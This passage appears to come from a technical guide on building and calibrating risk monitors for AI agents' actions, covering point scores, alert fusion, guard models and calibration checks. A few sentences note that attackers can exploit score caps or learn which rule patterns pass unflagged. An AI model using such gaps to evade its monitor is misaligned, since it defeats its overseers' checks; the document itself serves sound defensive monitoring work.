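Narayanan and Nagaraj's score starts with the agent's possible impact (1 to 10) multiplied by its autonomy (1 to 5). Each tool then adds 0.5 points if it can only read internal data, and up to 5 if it can do something irreversible, such as a wire transfer. In a plain sum, a document-indexing agent with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools would score 2 + 30 = 32. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead cap the tool points at 20, then add 60% of the impact-autonomy product to 40% of the capped tool points, so the agent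 scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2.

The 60/40 weighting accounts for more of that drop than the cap does. The agent would score 22 with the cap alone, but the weighting alone would put it at 13.2, already below the 15.2 needed to leave the lowest of the three risk tiers.

Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools alone can't move an agent out of the lowest tier, since they add at most 8 points. But they overstate this result when they call the score immune to inflation by the number of tools. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9 before any tools, and forty read-only tools would add 8 points and move it up a tier.

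The cap also hides real differences. Four tools for irreversible actions reach the 20-point limit, so a fifth adds no points, and 40 read-only tools get the same tool score as those four.

In the running example, suppose all credential rules share a cap of 70 points. A single hit still scores 56 points, and a double hit scores 70, which gives an estimate of 2.5%. That is close to the truth, but only because the cap happens to be near the correct total of 72. If the hits were independent, the correct total would be 112 points, and the cap would remove 42 of them. Attackers could also exploit a cap, because once an action reaches it, further suspicious steps in the same category add no points.

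### Choosing a repair

The results for a double hit on A and B are:

| Method | Points | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 112 | 32% |
| Count the group once | 56 | 1.0% |
| Highest plus 0.2 × the rest | 67 | 2.0% |
| Divide by rank^1.5 | 76 | 3.7% |
| Cap at 70 | 70 | 2.5% |
| True value in the running example | 72 | 2.9% |
| True value if the hits were independent | 112 | 33% |

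All four repairs are much more accurate than the plain sum in the running example, but much too low if the hits are independent. Without counts, a team can't know which situation it is in.

One advantage of the repairs over the regression in the previous section is that they leave a lone hit with its full points. An action that sets off only B keeps its correct probability of about 1.0%, whereas the regression gave it 0.18%. With a weighting of 0.3, Google's formula is nearly right for A alone, B alone and both together. A team could choose roughly that weighting even with no examples of harmful actions that set off both rules, because the 3.2% limit from the harmless counts caps the second hit at about 18 of its 56 points.

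Applying the same discount to every rule distorts the estimate when some hits are independent. For example, suppose an action with a 75% true probability of harm triggers A, B and the independent rule C, which is worth 68 points. A plain sum gives 98% because it counts A and B as separate evidence. Google's formula with the default weighting gives about 9% because it keeps C's points in full and discounts A and B as if they were near-copies of C.

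A better method is to put A and B in one group, discount only within the group, and add C's points in full. This gives about 70% with a weighting of 0.2 and 76% with 0.3. The groups should be based on measured overlap, not just category names, since two rules about credentials may be independent and two rules from different categories may fire on the same harmless jobs.

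## Modelling how alerts occur together

Discounting overlapping hits is a substitute for measuring how often each combination of hits occurs in harmful and harmless actions. Security researchers have worked on such combinations since at least 2001. They call the problem alert fusion, in which software has to combine several detectors' alerts about the same events into one judgement.

### Merging alerts about one incident

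The simplest kind of fusion turns all the alerts about one incident into one report. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, compare each new alert with the existing reports in five steps:

1. Find the features that the alert and the report have in common, such as the source address, the target, the type of attack and the time.
2. Give each shared feature a similarity from 0 to 1. Two different source addresses on the same subnet score high, for example, while the score for time drops to 0.5 after an hour.
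3. Reject the match if any feature falls below its minimum similarity.
4. Otherwise, average the similarities, giving more weight to features that should match if the alerts are related.
5. Merge the alert into the most similar report if the average passes a threshold, or start a new report if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent reads a key, which sets off rule A, and sends data in its next action, which sets off rule B. The two alerts match on session (similarity 1, weight 1) and time (similarity 1, weight 0.5), and partly on type of risk (similarity 0.4, weight 0.5). The weighted average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.85, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would merge them. Requiring a minimum similarity of 1 for session would keep alerts from different sessions separate, however well everything else matched.

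Valdes and Skinner adjust the weights to the situation. For example, they give the source address a low weight for attacks in which the attacker fakes it. They also change the minimums to suit the task. Requiring the same detector and the same type of attack collects repeated alerts. Dropping the detector requirement merges reports from different detectors, and relaxing the attack type requirement links the stages of a longer attack.

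In three weeks of live traffic, this reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 reports. One report combined ten small port scans from two addresses over six days, which an analyst reading single alerts could easily have missed. In a simulated attack, just grouping repeated alerts cut more than 1,000 alerts to about 60. These figures don't show that the merges were correct, since a system that merged everything would have reduced the number even more.

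Merging also doesn't determine how strong the alerts are as combined evidence. Valdes and Skinner give a report the highest priority among its alerts, so the group counts only as much as its highest-priority alert. The report still lists all its alerts, so a team can use the combination as evidence.

### Ranking whole patterns

*Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, 2008) treats the whole pattern of alerts as a single observation. A team using this method calculates each pattern's likelihood ratio from how often it occurs with and without an attack. The team ranks the patterns by this ratio and flags those above a cut-off, which depends on how harmful missed attacks and false alarms are.

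Their example has two detectors. In the pattern 01, only the second fires; in 10, only the first. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, use the same example and give the frequencies behind the ratios:

| Pattern | Share of attacks | Share of harmless events | Likelihood ratio | Attacks caught if flagging down to here | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
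| 11 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 00 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 70% | 20% |
| 01 | 20% | 50% | 2/5 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 100% | 100% |

Here, the absence of alerts from both detectors is stronger evidence of an attack than an alert from only one. That could happen if normal activity nearly always sets off exactly one detector, while attackers tend to set off both or neither.

No sum of points can produce this ranking. Suppose an alert from the second detector is worth *b* points. Ranking 00 above 01 requires *b* to be negative, because the two patterns differ only in that alert, but ranking 11 above 10 requires *b* to be positive. Using a sum anyway can produce many more false positives. Flagging every alert from the second detector catches 70% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 60%, whereas flagging 11 and 00 catches 70% with a rate of 20%.

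Two detectors allow 16 possible rules for which patterns of alerts to flag, but ranking the patterns by likelihood ratio leaves only five rules worth considering. Barreno and colleagues prove that no other rule using the same alerts catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Their proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma and doesn't assume that the detectors are independent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the lemma to agents that use tools. For any limit on missed violations, a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the fewest needless blocks, provided the monitor can decide borderline cases at random. In the running example, a team that could accept a false-positive rate of at most 1% would flag two thirds of double hits, chosen at random, and catch 30% of harmful actions. The result holds for fixed frequencies, so it gives no guarantee once attackers learn which patterns get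 through.

In the running example, scoring one point per hit ranks the patterns correctly. The pattern method also gives the right probability, because its ratio of 30 for a double hit includes the overlap.

### A test on web traffic

Gu and colleagues tested their method on a 30-minute trace of web traffic, about five million packets, from Georgia Tech's College of Computing. They used half for training and half for testing, and added attacks generated with hacking tools. The base rate was 0.00082, or about one in 1,200, which is close to the rate in the running example.

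They combined three detectors. Snort looks for the signatures of known attacks, PAYL looks for unusual byte frequencies in the content, and NetAD looks for unusual values in 48 fixed positions. An alert from PAYL alone deserved priority over alerts from both Snort and NetAD without PAYL, so ranking these cases by the number of alerts would have put them in the wrong order.

A weighted sum could still get them right by giving PAYL more points than the other two combined, so this is an argument against equal points but not against adding points. The result comes from half an hour of traffic and one set of staged attacks, and Snort might do better against attacks that match its signatures more closely.

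*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives a more recent example of one signal dominating. Its default weighted sum of three signals had an AUROC of 0.523 on test conversations, barely better than guessing. The best weights found by a search raised this to 0.784, but they put 95% of the weight on one signal and none on another.

### Too many patterns

Each new rule doubles the number of possible patterns of alerts. Ten rules allow 1,024 patterns, so a team with 1,000 harmful actions would have fewer than one per pattern on average. Twenty rules allow about a million.

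Barreno and colleagues could process 20 detectors within a minute, but estimated that 30 would take over 12 hours and 40 would take almost a year and a half. Faster computers and software that skips patterns that never occur can reduce the computing time, but they don't supply the missing harmful examples.

Barreno and colleagues give any pattern of alerts that has never occurred a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability at the base rate. On four public data sets, with five detectors each, this and similar special treatment of zero counts worked better than adding one to every count. But using a ratio of 1 could be dangerous in an agent monitor, because an attack that set off ten rules in a new combination would be assigned a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a tenth of the figure for a routine hit on rule A alone.

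A team with few harmful cases can count how often each combination of alerts occurs among harmless actions and assume independence only among harmful ones. In the running example, this gives an estimate that both rules fire on 60% × 50% = 30% of harmful actions, compared with a measured 1.5% of harmless ones. The ratio is 20, and the estimated probability of harm is 2.0%. This is below the true 2.9%, but much closer to it than the 33% from assuming independence in both classes.

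Another compromise is to add an interaction term, an extra weight that applies only when two particular rules both fire. With one for A and B, logistic regression starts an action at −114 points, adds 48 for each hit and subtracts 32 if both occur. This reproduces all four probabilities in the running example, apart from rounding, and corrects ordinary regression's score for B alone. An interaction term would also fix the two-detector example by adding 62 points when both detectors raise an alert.

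Forty rules have 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so a team can't include every interaction. Even a single interaction is hard to estimate from little data. With 20 harmful actions, only about one would set off B alone, and the estimate of −32 could plausibly fall between −68 and +4. With 1,000 harmful actions, the range would narrow to −37 to −27. It makes sense to include only pairs that overlap heavily in harmless traffic or that engineers have reason to suspect, and to penalise large weights.

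Tree models can account for combinations of rules without a list of pairs. A decision tree splits the actions by whether one rule fired, then splits each group by another rule, and so on. The estimate for each final group is the share of its actions that were harmful. Forty rules can produce about a trillion patterns, and a tree with 20 final groups places each pattern in one of them, so a new pattern gets its group's estimate instead of the base rate.

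The usual way of growing a tree picks the most informative single rule at each step, so it can miss two rules that are informative only together, such as one for turning off a log and one for deleting a backup. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They often predict better than one tree, but engineers can't read hundreds of trees as they can a table of points. Trees also need enough harmful actions in each final group.

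A small team may find it more practical to divide the rules into groups by measured overlap. Forty rules in eight groups of five have only 8 × 32 = 256 patterns to count. The team can use a table of patterns within each group and add the log ratios across groups, as long as hits in different groups are close to independent within each class.

### Belief scores without a prior

All these methods need examples of attacks, and turning a likelihood ratio into a probability also requires a base rate. In *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2011), Zomlot, Sundaramurthy and colleagues considered the base rate hard or impossible to obtain. Snort produced hundreds of thousands of alerts a day for their department's couple of hundred machines, and most were false.

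Dempster-Shafer theory lets analysts leave some of their belief unassigned. If they trust an alert only slightly, they can put 0.1 on "attack", 0 on "no attack" and 0.9 on "unknown". Zomlot and colleagues converted words in Snort's documentation into such numbers: 0.01 for "unlikely", 0.33 for "possible", 0.66 for "likely" and 0.99 for "probable".

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their beliefs. An attack remains unknown only if both sources leave it unknown, so the combined belief is:

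belief in attack = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

This is the noisy-OR formula again, and it double counts in the same way. Zomlot and colleagues correct for this double counting when two conclusions rest on some of the same Snort signatures. In their example, the conclusions have beliefs of 0.68 and 0.60, which Dempster's rule would combine into 0.872 without the correction.

The second conclusion rests on two signatures with quality scores of 0.6 and 0.01, and the first conclusion also uses the stronger one. That signature provides 0.6/0.61, or 98%, of the second conclusion's support. Taken separately, the first conclusion has a belief of 0.68 and the second 0.60. With the correction, the probability that the first conclusion is trustworthy if the second is trustworthy is 0.68 + 0.98 × 0.32, or about 0.995. The probability that both are trustworthy is about 0.60 × 0.995 = 0.597. The combined belief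 is 0.68 + 0.60 − 0.597 = 0.683, so the second conclusion adds only about 0.003.

The correction needs only a record of which signature caused each alert, not labelled data. But it treats different signatures as independent. In the running example, A and B are different rules that fire on the same harmless jobs, so the correction would miss their overlap.

On two sets of simulated network traffic from 1998 and 1999, the alerts with the highest belief made up about 40% of all alerts and included about 80% of the true ones, about twice as many as a random selection of the same size would include. The corrected scores also ranked alerts better than Dempster's rule without the correction, and changing the four numbers by about 10% made almost no difference. Zomlot and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of these data sets and use them mainly to compare methods.

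They also showed results from live traffic to their department's system administrator, who found the ranking useful but the numbers hard to interpret. Most of the cases investigated were false alarms or inconclusive.

The administrator's difficulty is understandable, because a belief score isn't a frequency. *Alert Confidence Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems with Extended Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yu and Frincke, 2005) points out that Dempster-Shafer theory gives the probability that the evidence supports a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. If engineers in the running example labelled both rules "possible", a double hit would have a belief of 0.55, although only 2.9% of double hits are harmful.

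The theory also still needs a base rate. How far an analyst should trust an alert depends on how common attacks are, so the words "possible" and "likely" already include a rough guess at that rate. If attacks became ten times rarer, the scores would stay the same even though each alert would deserve less trust.

Yu and Frincke's own system makes a different hidden assumption. It assigns each detector's remaining belief to "no attack" and multiplies the detectors' beliefs, which gives the same answer as Bayes' formula with even prior odds. Reports of 0.02 and 0.7 combine to give 0.05. Reducing the first detector's weight to 0.2, because it is unreliable, raises the result to 0.52. In log-odds, the calculation is a weighted sum, so the method is another additive score.

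### Reasoning over related categories

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies a graphical model to text going into or out of a language model. A graphical model represents how uncertain facts depend on each other. Separate classifiers first estimate the probability that the text belongs to each category of unsafe content. Hand-written rules then connect the categories. For example, one rule might be that instructions for self-harm are a form of self-harm, and another that self-harm content is unsafe.

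The model considers every combination of true and false facts. It multiplies the classifiers' probabilities for a combination by a factor for each rule that the combination obeys. In an invented example, a classifier gives a category a probability of 0.7, another gives "unsafe" 0.5, and the rule "if the category applies, the text is unsafe" has a factor of 10:

| Category applies | Text is unsafe | From the classifiers | Factor for the rule | Product |
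|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 10 | 3.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 |
| No | No | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 |

The unsafe combinations have 5.00 of the total of 6.85, so the probability that the text is unsafe rises from 50% to 73%.

A graphical model can still double count. Adding a copy of the category, with its own copy of the rule, would raise the result to 88%. Whether the model avoids this depends on its factors, which Kang and Li fit to either labelled text or simulated scores. A simulated case is labelled unsafe if any category's score exceeds 0.5, so fitting to these cases produces something close to an any-hit rule. On the two data sets where Kang and Li compared the methods, fitting to simulated scores worked about as well as fitting to real data.

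Across six benchmarks, R²-Guard had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest score from the same category classifiers. The area is larger when a detector keeps its precision high as it catches more unsafe cases. The improvement is evidence that relations between categories help with ranking, but it doesn't show that the outputs are accurate probabilities.

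The number of combinations doubles with each category here too. Kang and Li therefore cluster related categories and reason about one cluster at a time, which took 6% as long as reasoning about all the categories together and was about as accurate. Someone still has to write the rules that connect the categories.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extends the approach to agent actions. A language model extracts rules from policy documents, and the software groups them by the type of action they govern. When an agent deletes data, the software checks only the rules about deletion. Each rule has a weight learned from labelled or simulated cases.

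Once the checks have settled every fact, the model's probability depends on the summed weights of the rules that the action obeys. ShieldAgent is therefore close to an additive point score, and it captures a combination of facts only when a single rule mentions them together. Chen and colleagues found the absolute probability too unstable to compare with a fixed threshold. They instead calculate the probability with and without the action, and allow the action if the difference is high enough.

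In a test on staged attacks against web agents, ShieldAgent had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Flagging a run whenever a language model judged that it broke any single rule gave false-positive rates of 15.0% and 18.1% for two kinds of attack, with lower accuracy. The weights may account for only part of this improvement, because ShieldAgent also used search tools and specially trained models to check the facts. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, at most about 2% of ShieldAgent's flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

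## Calibrating the output and checking it

A monitor may output points, a belief score or a supposed probability. A team can treat any of these as a score of unknown meaning and use labelled actions to find out how often actions with each score are harmful.

### From a score to a probability

The labelled actions used for calibration should not be the ones used to fit the model. A model does better on its training data than on new data, so calibrating on the training data gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, according to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A team therefore needs separate sets of actions for fitting, calibrating and checking. All the actions from one session should go in the same set, because they resemble each other.

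Suppose a team gives a hit on rule A 3 points and a hit on rule B 5, as in the earlier hand-set example, and labels all million actions:

| Total | Actions | Harmful | Observed rate | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 964,385 | 350 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 15,135 | 150 | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 5,045 | 50 | 1.0% | 0.66% |
| 8 | 15,435 | 450 | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The simplest calibration is to use the observed rate of harm at each point total as the probability, so 8 points means 2.9%. If there are many possible totals, the team groups them into bands. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, found that grouping scores this way significantly improved naive Bayes probabilities. Wide bands assign the same probability to actions with different risks, while narrow bands contain too few harmful cases for a reliable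 estimate. With five harmful cases in a band, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the observed rate to more than double it.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(*A* × score + *B*))

This is logistic regression with the score as its only input. For the table, *A* is −0.54 and *B* is 7.72, so each point multiplies the odds of harm by 1.7. Platt scaling suits small samples because it estimates only two numbers, but it assumes that every point raises the log-odds equally. In the running example, the first hit raises them much more than the second, so the curve gives an action that sets off only A a probability of 0.22%, less than a quarter of the true rate. The scikit-learn documentation also warns that Platt scaling can perform poorly when one class is much rarer than the other, as harmful actions usually are.

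Temperature scaling, which is simpler still, divides a model's log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It chooses the probabilities *p* that minimise

Σ (*y* − *p*)²

where *y* is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The software starts with the observed rates and merges neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order. The rates in the table never fall as the total rises, so isotonic regression would return them unchanged. In a smaller sample, 17 of 1,500 actions with 3 points might be harmful (1.1%), and 3 of 500 with 5 points (0.6%). Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give both 20 out of 2,000, or 1.0%.

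Isotonic regression can correct any rising curve, but it overfits small samples. scikit-learn recommends it for more than about 1,000 cases. At the running example's base rate, 1,000 actions would contain about one harmful case, so the number of harmful cases is a better guide to whether the sample is large enough. Estimates for the highest scores are especially unreliable. If only one action in the calibration set has the highest score and it was harmful, every later action that scores at least as high will get a probability of 100%.

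### What calibration cannot fix

Platt scaling and temperature scaling preserve the order of the scores, as long as a higher score means more risk. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. None of these methods can correct a ranking that double counting has distorted.

In the earlier example with rule C, naive Bayes estimated a 2.1% risk for actions that set off only C and a 31% risk for those that set off A and B but not C, although the true rates were 3.5% and 2.6%. Platt scaling would lower both estimates but leave them in the wrong order. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both 2.7%, which is right on average but hides the higher risk of actions that set off only C. To fix the order, the team has to change the model, for example by adding an interaction term for A and B.

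Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibration Is Not Control* that recalibrating a score with a strictly increasing function doesn't change which threshold policies are available, if the operator can choose any threshold. They tested this on agents doing simulated household tasks, where a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. Platt scaling cut one score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions. When a learned failure score was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, and the controller couldn't use the score to tell which was better.

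Recalibration changes decisions if the threshold is a fixed number. A monitor that blocks actions above 5% would block every double hit when the estimate is 33%, but none after calibration lowers the estimate to 2.9%.

### Checking the estimates

A reliability table compares the estimates with what happened. This one is for naive Bayes in the running example, which treats A and B as independent:

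| Rules that fired | Actions | Average estimate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 964,385 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| A only | 15,135 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| B only | 5,045 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Both | 15,435 | 33% | 2.9% |

Calibration in the large compares the average estimate with the base rate. Here the average estimate is 0.56% and the base rate is 0.10%, so the monitor overestimates risk by a factor of 5.6. This check can miss errors that cancel out.

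The calibration slope measures whether the estimates are too spread out. The team finds it by fitting a logistic regression that predicts harm from the log-odds of each estimate. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means high estimates are too high and low ones too low. The slope here is 0.56. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a good average and a good slope don't guarantee accurate estimates. The Platt estimates in the first table have the right average and a slope of exactly 1 on those data, yet they understate the risk of A alone by a factor of more than four.

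The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.00242 for naive Bayes, 0.00100 for a monitor that gives every action 0.1%, and 0.00098 for one that gives the correct probability for each pattern. The higher score for naive Bayes reflects its double counting, but the score barely separates a useful monitor from a useless one because harm is so rare. The score also depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a lower score doesn't always mean better calibration.

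Many studies of language models report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between estimates and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Double hits make up only 1.5% of actions here, so naive Bayes has an ECE of only 0.5 percentage points even though its estimate for double hits is 30 points too high. A monitor that always output 0% would have an even lower ECE of 0.1 points.

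A team should therefore check the highest-risk bands separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does something similar for guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. It counts the wrong decisions a model makes with more than 90% confidence. Some of the best classifiers in its tests, such as Qwen3Guard, had less reliable confidence.

### How many labels a 1% estimate needs

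Suppose a monitor gives a group of actions a 1% probability of harm, and reviewers label a random sample of the group. If the observed rate is exactly 1%, the true rate could plausibly be in these ranges:

| Actions labelled | Harmful | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.9% to 1.1% |

A thousand labels are enough to rule out a rate of 5%, but not to tell 1% from 1.5%. If a team needs only an upper limit on the rate, finding no harmful actions among 300 labeled ones makes a rate above 1% unlikely.

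Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Meeting that minimum in the 1% group alone would take 20,000 labels. The running example has 20,180 single hits per million actions, so the monitor would have to process about a million actions to supply them. Checking the 2.9% estimate for double hits to the same standard would take about 6,900 labels, and checking the estimate for actions that set off neither rule would take about 550,000.

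More labels don't correct a reviewer's bias. If reviewers wrongly mark one in every 200 harmless actions as harmful, a true harmful-action rate of 1% will look like about 1.5%, however many actions they label.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Test sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic. Suppose half the cases in a test set are harmful, and a monitor calibrated on it gives an action a 90% probability of harm. In log-odds, Bayes' formula adds the log likelihood ratio to the log-odds of the base rate. If the evidence behaves the same way in the test set and in real traffic, the log likelihood ratio is the same in both. Subtracting the equation for the test set from the equation for real traffic removes it:

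new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new base rate − log-odds of the old base rate

A probability of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. The log-odds of the base rate are 0 in the test set and −6.91 when one action in 1,000 is harmful. The new log-odds are therefore 2.20 − 6.91 = −4.71, which is a probability of 0.9%. In terms of odds, 9 to 1 becomes 9 to 999. The same correction gives these results for other estimates:

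| Estimate on a half-harmful test set | If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, addresses the problem of classifiers trained on data with the wrong base rate. On a scale where 10 points double the odds, a team would correct for this by subtracting 100 points from every total. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves an estimate of 50% at 50%.

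The correction works only if the estimates were calibrated on the test set and the scores of harmful and harmless actions each have the same distribution in deployment as in that set. Suppose the harmless test cases were too easy, and real harmless actions get the monitor's 90% score three times as often as the test cases did. The likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 9, and the true probability of harm is 0.3% instead of 0.9%. Attackers who learn to avoid the rules can also change the ratio.

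Correcting for a change in the base rate can move estimates in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested on patients of whom 44% did. The correction would have raised every estimate by 0.56 in log-odds, but the estimates were already too high and needed to be lowered by about 1.04.

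The correction is also wrong when the team chose which cases to label by their hits. If reviewers label only actions that set off at least one rule, 1.8% of their sample is harmful, but the 2.9% rate for actions with two hits is already correct. Adjusting it to a base rate of 0.1% would wrongly reduce it to 0.16%.

Finally, the team needs to know the new base rate. Labelling a random sample of actions is a more reliable way to estimate it than counting flags, because the number of flags also changes with the false-positive rate. Suppose the false-positive rate for double hits rises from 1.5% to 1.6% because agents have started doing more routine logins. A team that attributed the extra flags to harmful actions would estimate the base rate at 0.33% instead of 0.1%.

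### NEXUS

The *NEXUS* monitor, which combines fixed rules with a calibrated probability, checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. A logistic regression estimates the risk from nine features of the plan:

- the number of steps
- three yes-or-no features for irreversible steps, sensitive steps and deletions
- the numbers of file, database and network steps
- the estimated total cost
- the number of different tool categories

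The monitor blocks any plan with two or more critical violations. If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the estimated risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user. If there are no critical violations, it asks the user about a high-severity violation and requests a revision for a medium one. If no rule fires, it asks the user when the estimated risk is at least 0.70.

The researchers generated 428 synthetic cases from nine templates and set aside 60 of the training cases for calibration. The results on 128 test cases were:

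| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The paper states that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE, but its figures show that isotonic regression's was lower by 0.001. That difference means little on 128 cases, and the paper's other reason for choosing Platt scaling, that isotonic regression might overfit 60 cases, is sound. The paper also gives sizes of 300, 63 and 128 for the three splits, which add up to 491, not 428, so either a figure is wrong or some cases appear in more than one split.

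Even after calibration, the risk score was not a good detector on its own. With a threshold of 0.70, it caught 38% of unsafe plans, while the rules caught 94%. The score was useful for choosing the response. It changed 35 of the 128 decisions from asking the user to blocking, and all 35 changes were correct.

About 80% of the test plans were unsafe, so a risk of 0.75 was slightly below average. Suppose the calibration cases had the same mix as the test plans, and the features behaved the same way in real traffic. If one real plan in 1,000 were unsafe, a plan scored 0.75 would then have a 0.07% chance of being unsafe. A team adopting this monitor would need to correct the probabilities and choose new thresholds.

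### Scores from language models

A monitor can also ask a language model how likely an action is to be harmful. The model can state a number, or the software can read the probability that the model assigns to an answer such as "unsafe". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that one can be well calibrated when the other is not. The number may be the model's confidence in its verdict rather than the probability of harm. If a model is 90% confident that an action is safe, its estimate of the risk is 10%.

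Stated confidence tends to be high and coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, in which most stated confidence values fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of 5, so a scale from 0 to 100 may have only five values in regular use. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when GPT-4o judged other models' answers, its confidence clustered between 90% and 100% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 39 to 47 percentage points.

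A judge's measured calibration depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) tested eight judges that compared pairs of answers. The ECE of their stated confidence was 7 to 21 points on questions with a correct answer, but only 1 to 8 points on an easier benchmark. A judge that always gives 95% confidence looks calibrated if the questions are easy enough for it to be right 95% of the time.

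Radharapu and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate confidence from each judge's internal activations. It reduced the ECE to between 2 and 12 points on the questions with a correct answer. On the easier benchmark, its estimates were too low and usually did worse than the judges' stated confidence. A team needs access to the model's internals to use such a probe.

Asking a model to state a probability can work better than reading its internal probability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers. The average calibration error across probability bands was 0.12 for the probabilities it stated and 0.27 for those read from its output. The stated probabilities were still unreliable. When the judge gave one answer about a 69% chance of being better, that answer won only 46% of the time.

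*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same pattern for harmful content. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and stated confidence on a 1 to 10 scale was better calibrated than the internal probabilities. But the internal probabilities were better at identifying which decisions were likely to be wrong, so a team with few reviewers might prefer them. Temperature scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. The fitted temperature for Llama 3.1 8B was 9.0, which turns a confidence of 99% into 62%.

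Half of Hu's test items were harmful, so the overall scores understate how poorly calibrated some of these models would be in ordinary traffic. Llama's ECE was 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. If nearly all traffic were harmless and the model behaved the same way, its ECE would be close to 0.73. These are small models, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but a team would still have to check their calibration at its own base rate of harm.

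Guard models do somewhat better in Hu's comparison, but they are often overconfident too. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' responses. On prompts designed to get around safety rules, one guard had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9 points.

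Some newer guards address calibration directly. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words while it writes a response. These estimates generally become better calibrated as the guard processes more of the response.

An agent's confidence in its own action deserves particular suspicion. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's own.

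### When to recalibrate

A guard's calibration can worsen when the agent changes. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran one guard on responses from ten models, and its expected calibration error ranged from 3 points on Qwen's responses to 30 on Solar's. Each model contributed only part of the test set, so some of that variation may be due to chance. A team should still check the calibration before moving a monitor to a new agent.

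New tools can have a similar effect if they change the format of the logs. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) tested public guard models on agent logs and company-specific policies. Each had an ECE above 30 points on at least one kind of input it had not been trained on. One small guard had an ECE of 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses, but 49 on agent logs. When retrained on several formats, it had an ECE on agent logs of 22 points with temperature scaling and 8 with training that penalised overconfidence. A calibration fitted to one format may therefore not carry over to another.

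When the team adds, removes or edits a rule and refits the points, it should also recalibrate. A new version of a language-model judge needs a new calibration too, even if the instructions and the scale stay the same. Users' behaviour and attackers' methods can change without notice, so the team should keep labelling a random sample. Heart surgeons' established risk scores also need to be re-estimated periodically, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

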